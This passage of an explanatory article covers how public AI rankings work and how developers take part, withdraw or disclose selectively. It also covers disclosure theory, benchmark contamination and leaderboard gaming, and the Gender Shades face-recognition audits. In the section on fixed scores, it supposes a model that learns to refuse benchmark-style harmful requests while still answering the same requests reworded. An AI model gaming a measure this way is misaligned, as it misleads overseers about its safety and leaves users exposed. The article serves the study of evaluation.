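# Taking Part in, and Withdrawing from, Public Rankings of AI Safety and Capability

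## How AI rankings work and how a company can refuse one

Public rankings of artificial intelligence (AI) put models, or the companies that develop them, in order of capability, safety or openness. Private firms, universities, non-profits and government bodies publish them. Taking part is mostly voluntary. A developer can help a ranker, ignore it, or try to keep its models off the list. The effect of that choice depends largely on how the ranking works, because many rankers don't need the developer's help.

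### Four kinds of ranking

Most rankings of models start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's results. A leaderboard is a public list that orders models by benchmark scores or by users' votes. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) compares 24 leaderboards and finds no common standard for designing one.

Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, runs an automated leaderboard. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the November 2026 version of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One benchmark gives the model 91 office tasks from simulated business projects and requires finished documents. Another asks 3,000 factual questions and marks the model down for inventing answers.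 The score depends partly on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which provides its tools, memory, prompts and retries. For the office tasks, the harness provides a tool for running code, allows up to 500 turns and blocks internet access. A model might do better or worse under other conditions. Small grading choices also affect scores. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading one coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because the old limit had failed programs that were correct but slow.

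Voting leaderboards rank models by people's preferences instead of scoring them against an answer key. On Arena, the best-known voting leaderboard, a visitor asks a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. The interviewees distrusted rankings in general but consistently preferred voting leaderboards to those with fixed tests.

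A scorecard grades companies, rather than models, on their practices or disclosures. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators; Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard on how much developers disclose, covered 13 companies, according to Stanford University (2025).

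Government testers are the newest publishers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and publishes some of the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more countries now have similar government-backed institutes. Their reports don't always rank the models, but readers can use the published results to compare them.

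### What the ranker needs from the company

Much of this work is rating without consent, which means ranking an organisation from public evidence or ordinary customer access, without its cooperation. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), anyone with enough computing power can download and test it. If the developer keeps the weights private but sells access, the ranker can open an account. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* covers both kinds of model, and its speed figures describe what paying customers get rather than the hardware's maximum. Developers still have a little influence. Artificial Analysis lets a reasoning model write answers up to the maximum length its developer states, and uses the developer's recommended setting for the randomness of the output if there is one.

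Scorecards also rely mostly on public documents. To gather information that isn't public, the Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey of 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but all nine received grades.

Other rankers wait for submissions. TabArena, a leaderboard for machine learning on tables of data, accepts results from contributors. MTEB, one of the 24 leaderboards in the 2025 comparison, accepts models along with scores that the submitter has already computed. TTS-Arena, a voting site for synthetic speech, lets developers submit a model by email for anonymous testing before release. Developers have much more control in these cases, since they choose which model to submit and when.

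Testing a model before release requires the most cooperation from its developer. The public can't use or download the model yet, so a government tester that wants to examine it in time to influence its release has to ask the developer for access. After launch, the tester can use the model as any customer can, but it still needs the developer's help for anything more, such as a version with the safeguards switched off.

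### Ways of refusing

Withdrawal means refusing or ceasing to take part in a ranking, whether or not the ranker continues to rank the organisation. In most forms of withdrawal, the organisation stays on the list.

| What the company does | Does it still appear in the ranking? |
|---|---|
| Leaves a survey unanswered | Yes, with a grade that rests on public evidence |
| Withholds a model | The model is missing, but the company's other models stay |
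| Omits a score from a launch announcement | Yes, if somebody else runs the benchmark; otherwise there is a blank |
| Forbids testing by contract | Yes, unless the ranker complies or loses its access |
| Has a result removed | That result goes, though the ranker may keep a public trace of it |
| Declares the benchmark unfit | Yes, until the ranker retires the benchmark |

Omitting a score is the easiest of these and the hardest to interpret. Stanford HAI compared what developers reported for seven leading models. Nearly all gave results on the standard capability benchmarks, but most entries for safety, fairness and factuality benchmarks were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of those. Stanford HAI points out that the laboratories do test for safety internally but seldom publish results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare, so an empty entry does not prove that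 nobody ran the test.

A company can also refuse a ranking in part, by submitting some results and withholding others. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for a tamper-proof leaderboard, uses the term "selective submission" for testing several versions in private and submitting only those that score well. The wider habit of publishing favourable results and leaving out the others is usually called selective disclosure. Selective disclosure damages a ranking more than an open refusal does, because the list looks complete.

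Whether a company can have a result removed depends on the ranker's rules. *Mizan* (2026) describes a national benchmark for Iraqi Arabic with unusually strict ones. Its maintainers found two published runs with scores near zero on a single part of the test, one of them below what random guessing would give, and traced the scores to faulty infrastructure. They publicly retracted both runs, kept the revoked certificates on record and tested the models again. A newer run can replace a sound result, but the old one stays on record, so a developer cannot have an accurate score erased just because it dislikes it.

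Contract terms and public criticism work more indirectly. A ban on publishing test results gives the developer a reason to close a ranker's account, but it is a weak defence once the weights are public and others have copies. Calling a benchmark unfit doesn't by itself remove any results. The criticism may well be right, since rankers retire tests for the same reason, but it is easier to believe from a developer at the top of the ranking than from one that has just fallen.

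Refusing one ranking can make a company less likely to be included in another. The Future of Life Institute chose the companies for its 2026 scorecard based partly on Arena's leaderboard as of 11 April. It also considered evidence of continued investment and wanted to cover three continents. A developer whose models were missing from Arena would have had a weaker case for inclusion. However, the Institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date.

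### Why rankers fix their method, and what it costs

A ranking has a fixed method if the ranker publishes its indicators and scoring rules in advance and keeps them largely stable between editions. The first benefit is that readers can compare results over time. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so a change in indicators probably doesn't explain xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. The institute's method is only partly fixed, though, because its experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain, and a different panel could grade the same evidence differently.

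The other benefit is protection from favouritism. For a leaderboard that accepts submissions, *TabArena* (2025) requires that everyone submit in the same way, that every attempt be public, and that other people be able to reproduce the results. Unverified submissions go on a separate list. To verify one, the maintainers review the code and rerun a random sample of the tests. Making every attempt public matters most here, because it stops a developer from trying ten versions and showing only the best.

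The drawback of a stable, public test is that its questions become known. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, when a developer collects web text that includes the questions, and it raises the score without making the model more capable. Developers can also train for the test on purpose. Sadeghi and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can lose its value once people make it their target.

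Models also improve, and eventually the best ones score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, which is called saturation. This now happens quickly. Artificial Analysis added IFBench, a test of following instructions, to its index in August 2025 and removed it in June 2026, citing saturation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A high score alone doesn't show whether the model improved or had already seen the questions.

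Rankers have two main remedies, and each sacrifices some of the benefit of a fixed method. One is to keep the questions secret. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of its index based on private test material from 20% to 40% to make gaming harder. Outsiders then have to take more of the ranking on trust. The questions also aren't fully secret, because a ranker that tests a model through the developer's own service sends them to the developer's servers.

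The other remedy is to replace the tests, but then old and new scores are no longer comparable. Artificial Analysis said in the same announcement that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, and that the pace of progress had now forced it to make changes. Its version history lists nine versions between January and November 2026. The index started the year as an average of ten benchmarks, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported at the time. By November none of the ten remained in its January form, and only four had a successor of the same name. A model's January and November scores therefore come from different tests, although both are called Intelligence Index scores.

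### The reasons companies give

Companies that take part tend to talk about raising standards. When Reuters asked about the Future of Life Institute's grades in December 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards" (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. Both companies were answering questions about their grades, so their statements are at best indirect evidence of why they had joined. The Institute offers companies more concrete reasons to take part. Its press release called the companies' participation in the survey "a win for transparency" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Earlier that year,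 the Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed thorough survey answers among the things that set OpenAI apart, which placed second. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can earn credit for replying.

AI companies often give no reason for refusing to take part in a ranking. In July 2025 Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta left the Future of Life Institute's survey blank, and the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records only "None" for each. The blank responses could reflect contempt for the exercise, legal caution or a shortage of staff time. The bluntest comment Reuters received in December was xAI's "Legacy media lies", but that was apparently an automatic reply, and xAI had answered the survey for the December edition. Universities and law schools that left their rankings have explained more, often complaining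 that the formula rewards the wrong things. An AI company could make a credible version of that argument. Stanford HAI observes, for instance, that a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may not suit a medical one.

### Low scores before and after a refusal

Companies that refuse a ranking often score worse in it than companies that take part, but they may have scored worse even if they had taken part. Suppose that this year the companies that refuse average 40 points and the participants average 70, a gap of 30. If the same two groups averaged 42 and 69 last year, when all of them took part, the gap was already 27 points and has grown by only 3.

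Those 27 points are a selection effect, a difference between participants and refusers that existed before they made their choices. Only the remaining 3 could be a penalty for refusal, meaning a loss of score, rank, customers or reputation that the refusal caused. Even those 3 may have another cause. The refusers may have stayed away because they expected a bad year, or they may already have been declining, which can't be detected from a single earlier year.

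A company that refuses a ranking can lose points because the ranker awards them for taking part, or because its silence leaves the graders without evidence of something it does well. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. The company may also lose customers or reputation, but only if people notice that it is missing. Of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed, five had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models, and seven chose their models mainly on the advice of colleagues. Most of the eight were doctoral students, and they were recruited largely through one Canadian university, so the interviews are weak evidence of how a bank or a ministry buys AI. Still, if corporate buyers behave at all like these researchers, a developer could be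 missing from a leaderboard for some time before it lost a customer over it.

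## Theory and laboratory experiments on silence and on fixed scoring

A company loses nothing by refusing a ranking if readers draw no conclusion from the refusal, but economists have argued since the early 1980s that readers should take it as a sign of bad results. If readers do, every organisation except the worst does better by publishing its results, so nearly all of them publish. Economists call this argument unraveling.

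### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each firm knows its own quality and can publish it for free, but it cannot lie. Buyers know the five values but not which firm has which. While all five firms are silent, buyers value each product at the average, 50. The products at 70 and 90 are worth more than that, so their firms publish. Buyers now know that the silent firms are the ones at 10, 30 and 50, and they cut their estimate to 30. The firm at 50 then gains by publishing, the estimate falls to 20, and the firm at 30 publishes as well. Only the firm at 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its quality is 10.

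*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) works out a more general version, and Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year. Milgrom imagines a salesman whose commission grows with the quantity he sells. The salesman knows several facts about the product and may conceal any of them, but he can't misstate them, because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. He may also be vague, for example by saying only that the quality is "at least 30". The buyer responds with extreme scepticism and assumes the worst that the statement allows, so she reads "at least 30" as 30. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom says this result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect any withholding.

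The logic resembles that of a used-car market in which owners of good cars refuse to sell at an average price. When they leave, the average quality of the cars on offer falls, the price falls with it, and the owners of the next-best cars leave too. Jeremy Bertomeu shows that the two problems are formally equivalent and that unraveling corresponds to the breakdown of the car market. In the disclosure problem, the good firms leave the silent group instead of the market.

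If AI rankings met Milgrom's conditions, a developer with decent results would take part. Readers would otherwise assume it was the worst company in the field, and it would lose nothing by correcting them. Many developers leave surveys and benchmark entries blank, so at least one of the conditions must usually fail.

### What stops the chain

The simplest obstacle is cost. Suppose publishing costs each of the five firms 15 points. The firm at 70 still publishes, because it keeps 55 and silence is worth 50. After the estimate falls to 30, the firm at 50 publishes too, since it keeps 35. The estimate then falls to 20, but the firm at 30 would keep only 15 by publishing, so it stays silent along with the firm at 10, and the chain stops. Buyers undervalue the firm at 30 by 10 points, but correcting them would cost it 15. For an AI company, the cost might be staff time, a lawyer's review or a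 detail that helps a competitor. The firms that stay silent are still the weaker ones, but a reader who assumes the worst about all of them will be wrong about some.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study several senders who inform one audience when disclosure is costly. Under some conditions, each sender discloses less when the others disclose more, and an extra sender or better outside information can leave the audience worse off. Ratings made without a company's consent are one source of such information. If companies would otherwise have published similar facts at their own expense, a new ranker may partly replace their disclosures instead of adding to them.

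Readers may also be unsure whether a silent firm has a result at all, a possibility Ronald Dye modelled in 1985. Suppose there are ten firms, two at each of the five quality levels, and one firm in each pair has never run the test. Publishing is free again. The five untested firms have an average quality of 50. Among the tested firms, those at 90, 70 and 50 publish. That leaves seven silent firms, the five untested ones and the tested ones at 10 and 30, with an average of about 41. The tested firm at 30 gains about 11 points by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it from the other silent firms. This uncertainty also rewards risk-taking, since a firm can announce a success and pass off a failure as a test it never ran.

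Dye's condition fits AI safety results well, because an outsider who finds a blank entry can't tell whether the model was untested or did badly. It fits less well for a famous capability benchmark that every large developer runs routinely, so readers have more reason to be suspicious of a missing score there than on an obscure fairness test.

Buyers can learn from a firm's silence only if they notice it. Suppose that all five firms in the original example have results and can publish them for free, but half of the buyers never notice who is missing and value any silent firm at 50, while the other half reason as before. Once the firms at 50 and above have published, the attentive buyers value the silent ones at 20. The average over all buyers is then 35, so the firm at 30 is better off staying silent. Inattention by half of the buyers therefore has roughly the same effect as the disclosure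 cost of 15.

A firm that can choose among several rankers can also avoid publicizing a low score by picking a more favourable ranker. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice of certifier as "forum shopping". If one ranker gives a company 20 and another gives it 45, the company can advertise the 45 and not mention the 20. A reader who knows about both rankers can guess that the missing score is lower, but a reader who has heard only of the second has no reason to suspect that the company is withholding anything, because it has published a score.

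A single site can offer a similar choice by publishing several lists. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models producers who value first place on separate leaderboards, for instance among open-weight models or among models below a certain size or cost. Such a producer may enter a model with no chance of topping the overall list because it could win a smaller one. Extra categories can therefore draw in producers who would otherwise stay away. They also give more producers a first-place ranking to advertise, which makes each one less informative.

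### Silence in the laboratory

People may also notice silence but fail to reason about it as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the chain of disclosure began but was not completed.

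The researchers also asked players what they believed, and found that the failure came from receivers' mistaken beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many thought too well of senders who disclosed nothing.

Many receivers were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback. People may therefore need to see repeatedly what was withheld before they learn to distrust silence. Buyers of AI models get little such feedback. A bank that picks a model with no published score on a safety benchmark will probably never learn what the score would have been. An independent ranker can supply some of this feedback by later running the benchmark and publishing the result.

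A two-player game simplifies a real market, where buyers could be more or less suspicious of silence than the receivers were. Competitors and journalists can point out a missing result, which should make buyers more suspicious, but buyers may also overlook silence more easily than players in a game that consists of little else. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that silence automatically hurts a company, and it suggests that a company can benefit from guessing how naive its audience is.

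### How a fixed score redirects effort

A published score changes which work a participating company is rewarded for. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general problem in 1991. An employer wants an employee to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The more strongly the employer rewards the measured tasks, the more effort the employee takes away from the others.

Suppose a developer's safety team has 10 weeks to split between two tasks. It can train the model to refuse the kinds of harmful request that a public benchmark contains, or search for dangerous behaviour that no benchmark covers yet. The ranking measures only the first. Suppose also that *e* weeks on either task produce 20*e* − *e*² points of safety, so each extra week helps less than the one before.

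| Weeks on measured task | Weeks on unmeasured task | Published score | Unmeasured safety | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 8 | 2 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A developer that values both kinds of safety equally splits its 10 weeks evenly between the two tasks. If the ranking makes a measured point worth four times as much to the developer as an unmeasured one, it does best by spending eight weeks on the measured task and two on the unmeasured one. The published score rises from 75 to 96, while total safety falls from 150 to 132. A developer that cares only about the score spends all 10 weeks on the measured task, and total safety falls to 100.

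The damage depends on the team's time being fixed. If the developer also responds to the ranking by giving the team 15 weeks, the team, with the same four-to-one weighting, spends nine weeks on the measured task and six on the other. The score is then 99 and total safety rises to 183. A reader who sees only the published scores of 96 and 99 can't tell that the ranking reduced safety in the first case and increased it in the second.

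A scorecard with more indicators measures more of a company's work, but only work that the ranker can observe. If the ranker publishes the method in advance, companies can also see which work will not raise their scores.

In this example, the measured safety is at least real. Goodhart's law, introduced in the section on fixed methods, covers cases where it isn't. When a reward depends on a measure, the measure becomes a worse guide to the quality it stands for, to the extent that people can raise the measure more easily than the quality. A model might learn to refuse harmful requests written in the benchmark's style but still answer the same requests in different words, so that its score rises without the model becoming any safer.

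*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) applies the multitask problem to contests. In its model, a contestant's expected performance is the sum of the contributions from creative and mechanistic effort. Creative effort, such as devising a new method, raises performance more for contestants with greater expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as trying settings by brute force, raises it equally for everyone, and AI tools make this effort more productive. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the total. Competition leads weaker contestants, but not the strongest, to do more mechanistic work than they otherwise would. If AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, everyone relies on it and the ranking no longer shows who is better.

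To test this, Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to identify creative and mechanistic techniques in each script, and checked its judgements against those of people and other language models. In their regressions, stronger contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort than weaker ones, but about the same mechanistic effort. The stronger contestants also scored about 4% higher, so the rankings were informative. These competitions took place before the surge in generative AI that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The results therefore support the theory's account of a working contest, but don't test the collapse it predicts. The contestants were also individuals, so the results apply to AI companies only by analogy.

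If all developers chase the same score, they might end up building the same model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines this with a game in which developers divide investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. A developer's payoff is its weighted rate of wins against competitors, minus its costs. Developers with similar strengths can end up with similar mixes of capabilities. In one example, each of two developers has a speciality in which it is four times as productive as the other, and it is stable for each to invest only in its speciality. But in another example, two developers with very different methods of production arrive at almost exactly the same mix, because both respond to the same weights.

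Raman and colleagues then looked at data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to models from many developers. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, but kept their relative advantages in particular categories. Performance at the top became more crowded, while usage spread across more developers. This is evidence against the fear that a shared leaderboard makes all models interchangeable. It is weaker evidence of the leaderboard's own effect, because developers have commercial reasons to fix their weaknesses anyway, and Raman and colleagues don't assume that developers literally optimise for any particular leaderboard. Their model also has a bleaker implication for safety, since a developer that maximises this payoff won't invest at all in a capability that has no weight and contributes nothing to the others.

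### The race to overtake

Many benchmark scores matter to developers mainly because of the rank they produce. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model a benchmark designer who sets the rules and developers who then decide how much to train for the test. The developers know each model's underlying capability, but the designer doesn't. Extra training for the benchmark raises a model's score without improving that capability. Each developer is rewarded for its rank and pays for the extra training.

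Chen and colleagues ask whether this competition can settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing only its own effort. If it settles, the ranking puts the models in the right order, and no developer trains specially for the test. This is because a developer that will finish last anyway has no reason to spend money, so the developer just above it has no need to defend its place, and so on up the list. This outcome is stable only if, for every neighbouring pair, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth.

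When overtaking costs less than that, no such equilibrium exists. Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and the runner-up can overtake for 10, for a net gain of 50. The former leader responds with more training, and both keep adding training until another move would cost more than the 60 points at stake. One of them then gives up, the other no longer needs its extra training, and overtaking becomes worthwhile again. The paper's abstract states broadly that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem depends on this comparison of cost and reward. The condition is easiest to meet when scores are close together, as they are on saturated benchmarks and on very hard ones where every model does badly.

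The proposed remedy, called tune-before-test, is to train every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Further training then brings smaller gains, so a model needs more of it to overtake another. Chen and colleagues tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. That figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of up to 3,000 steps. The experiment also used only one family of models, with size as a proxy for capability, so its evidence is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its strength.

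Tune-before-test would also make it harder to rate closed models without the developer's consent. If a model's weights are private, a ranker can't retrain it unless the developer helps or sells a retraining service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method costs extra and may blur general ability with the ability to adapt. The second problem could be serious for safety benchmarks, because teaching every model to refuse the test's requests would change the behaviour that the ranker wanted to observe.

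In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen and colleagues find that a large gap in reward between neighbouring ranks encourages developers to train for the test, and that spreading rewards more evenly discourages it. *Performance Manipulation*, by Qiu and colleagues, finds instead that concentrating rewards on the top performers reduces manipulation. The results differ because developers in the first paper can only inflate their scores, while contestants in the second can also do creative work that the organiser values. To tell whether publicity for the winner does good or harm, a ranker would need to know which kind of effort it attracts. Rankers usually can't set the reward, though, because customers and investors decide what first place is worth.

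Developers in Chen and colleagues' game can't leave, and they would have no reason to, because even last place carries a reward of at least zero. If a low rank drove customers away, a weak developer would rather be absent, as long as readers didn't treat its absence as an equally bad sign. The case for withdrawing therefore depends on how sceptical readers are of absent developers, which makes the laboratory evidence relevant.

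Many leaderboards combine several tests, which affects how easily a developer can manipulate them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a test's data counts as manipulating the election. The paper's question is how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first.

The voting rule affects how many tests a developer must manipulate to take first place. Suppose one model scores 70 on each of five tests and another scores 66 on each. If the second model's developer trains on one test and gains 25 points there, the model's average rises to 71 and it takes first place. If the leaderboard instead counted how many tests each model won, the developer would have to manipulate three. Averages, which Artificial Analysis uses for its index, are easy to understand and preserve the size of each difference,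 but they also let a large gain on one test outweigh small deficits on all the rest.

### Repeated attempts at the same test

A score can stop reflecting real quality even when nobody has seen the questions. In a machine-learning competition, the organiser usually holds back some data for scoring and reports a result after each submission. Suppose that the hidden test has 100 yes-or-no answers and the leaderboard reports exact scores. A contestant can submit any set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see from the score whether each change was right. After about 100 submissions, the contestant knows every answer without having learned anything about the problem.

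Most contestants are less cynical, but ordinary trial and error has a milder version of the same effect because they keep changes that happen to suit the hidden data. By luck alone, the best of 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random will typically get about 66 of the 100 answers right, though it would do no better than 50 on new questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a related concern about developers who enter many models on Arena and can then select the best.

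Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that shows a contestant a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and that rounds the scores it shows. With a margin of five points, the trick of changing one answer at a time stops working, because each change moves the score by only one point and so the displayed score doesn't change. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard stays accurate even when contestants base each submission on earlier results. They also report that it withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

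*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) argues that something like the Ladder is inevitable, and works out what happens when one contestant holds many accounts. The hidden data the organiser needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. A company that can open new accounts or submit through partners therefore weakens the protection, and a limit on submissions helps only if the ranker knows who is behind them.

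The practical damage from reusing a test has sometimes been smaller than these arguments suggest. The classic example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by following the benchmark's original procedure. Models scored lower on the new images, but their order stayed largely the same. Readers who had used the old leaderboard to choose between two models would mostly have chosen the better one, but would have overestimated its performance.

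That is reassuring about repeated use of a test, but it applies only partly to language models. As Chen and colleagues point out, benchmarks like ImageNet traditionally supplied training data along with the test, so competitors prepared from the same material. Benchmarks for language models usually supply only the test, and each developer decides what to train on. A developer can collect examples that resemble the test without ever seeing its questions, and some developers may do this much more than others. The resulting distortion affects some models more than others and can change their order, which was preserved on ImageNet.

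## Before-and-after studies of organisations that were publicly graded

In theory, a public grade can improve an organisation's work, or it can divert effort towards whatever the grade measures. Researchers have looked for both effects by comparing organisations before and after they were graded. Higher scores alone don't show that the grade helped, because technology improves, and an organisation that has had an unusually bad year tends to do better in the next one. The stronger studies therefore include a comparison group of ungraded organisations. Any extra improvement among the graded organisations can be attributed to the grade only if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

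### Naming companies in face recognition

The study closest to today's AI rankings is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. The researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation because they used services available to any software developer.

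All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
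|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

About 270 of the photographs showed darker-skinned women. Microsoft's mistakes on these fell from roughly 56 to 4, while Amazon made about 85.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos rules out the explanation that all such software had become accurate by August 2018. It can't show that the named companies improved faster, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have started even higher and fallen just as much. The researchers also chose the two deliberately, Amazon because police used its software and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a high error rate, which suggests either that awareness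 isn't enough or that a small company needs longer to respond.

The companies' own announcements are better evidence that the audit led to the updates, since Microsoft and IBM both referred to it when they released their new versions. However, IBM released its version only 66 days after receiving the results, so it may already have been working on an update. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months and released theirs a day apart.

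The improvement on the test was large, but it may overstate the improvement in ordinary use because the second round used the same photographs as the first. The researchers hadn't shared the collection, but their paper explained how to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, so a company could have tuned its software to those faces. Software that guesses gender better also won't necessarily recognise individuals better. The audit didn't measure the harm done in trying to fix the problem. IBM later assembled a more varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose subjects had not agreed to this use.

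### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit as soon as the press reported it. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature of Amazon's Rekognition product. They tested the feature that describes a face, but police searching for a suspect use a separate one that matches a face to a known person.

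Wood was right that an error rate for gender is a poor guide to how often the software confuses two people, but this doesn't answer the finding about gender. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's argument that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told Congress that software sorting people by skin type or gender could be used for profiling even if it never identified anyone.

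Amazon also complained that the researchers had ignored confidence scores, the software's estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the same criticism. ITIF (2019) pointed out that IBM had rerun the audit itself and found an error rate of 3.46% instead of 16.97%. ITIF attributed the 16.97% figure to the first audit, but it came from the second. The rate in the first audit was 34.7%.

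The choice of threshold matters, since IBM got its low figure by counting only answers with at least 99% confidence. This leaves out the faces that are hardest for the software, and a customer may not do the same. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold to police, but an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said at the time that it set no threshold. Amazon's advice had also varied. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that an Amazon spokesperson had recommended at least 95% on the same day that a company blog post recommended 99%.

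Wood's last technical objection was that the researchers had used an old version of Rekognition. Amazon had released a new one in November 2018, three months after the retest. It had tested the new version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. If that result is right, Amazon may have fixed the problem before the researchers named the company. Buolamwini answered that Amazon had given too little information about its photographs to judge the test, and that some customers would still be using older versions. An independent test of the new version could have settled much of this dispute.

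### Amazon's absence from government tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already ran a public test of face recognition, but it covered only software that developers submitted, so Amazon could choose whether to take part. Raji and Buolamwini could test Rekognition without Amazon's consent because it was on sale.

AWS said in a post that outsiders couldn't download Rekognition and that testing its parts separately wouldn't reproduce what customers used. It offered to help NIST design a better test. Amazon revised this part of the post on 1 February 2019 to reflect "the current state of testing with NIST".

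In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 facial-recognition algorithms from 99 developers, but none from Amazon. Patrick Grother, who led the study, told the *Washington Post* that other companies with cloud services, including Microsoft, had managed to submit software and that the test was still open to Amazon (Harwell, 2019, *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*). On its Privacy SOS site, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts called Amazon's absence evidence that the company put its reputation ahead of independent testing.

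Microsoft's participation shows that a cloud company could take part, but not that the test would have measured the product Amazon's customers received. NIST says it tests algorithms, not the finished commercial products built on them. Amazon therefore had a reasonable objection to how readers might use the result, but a weaker case for not submitting anything. The ACLU's explanation is plausible, but the ACLU campaigned against police use of the technology and had no direct evidence of Amazon's motive.

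Staying out brought Amazon at least a little bad publicity, because the *Post* named it as a notable absentee in a story about other companies' results, but that isn't evidence that it lost customers. The larger change came in June 2020, after mass protests over racism and policing, when Amazon paused police use of Rekognition and IBM left the face-recognition market. In 2023, NIST divided its programme into one set of tests for recognising people and another for analysing faces. Participation in both is voluntary, so the results still cover only the developers that choose to submit software.

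### Compulsory and voluntary restaurant grades

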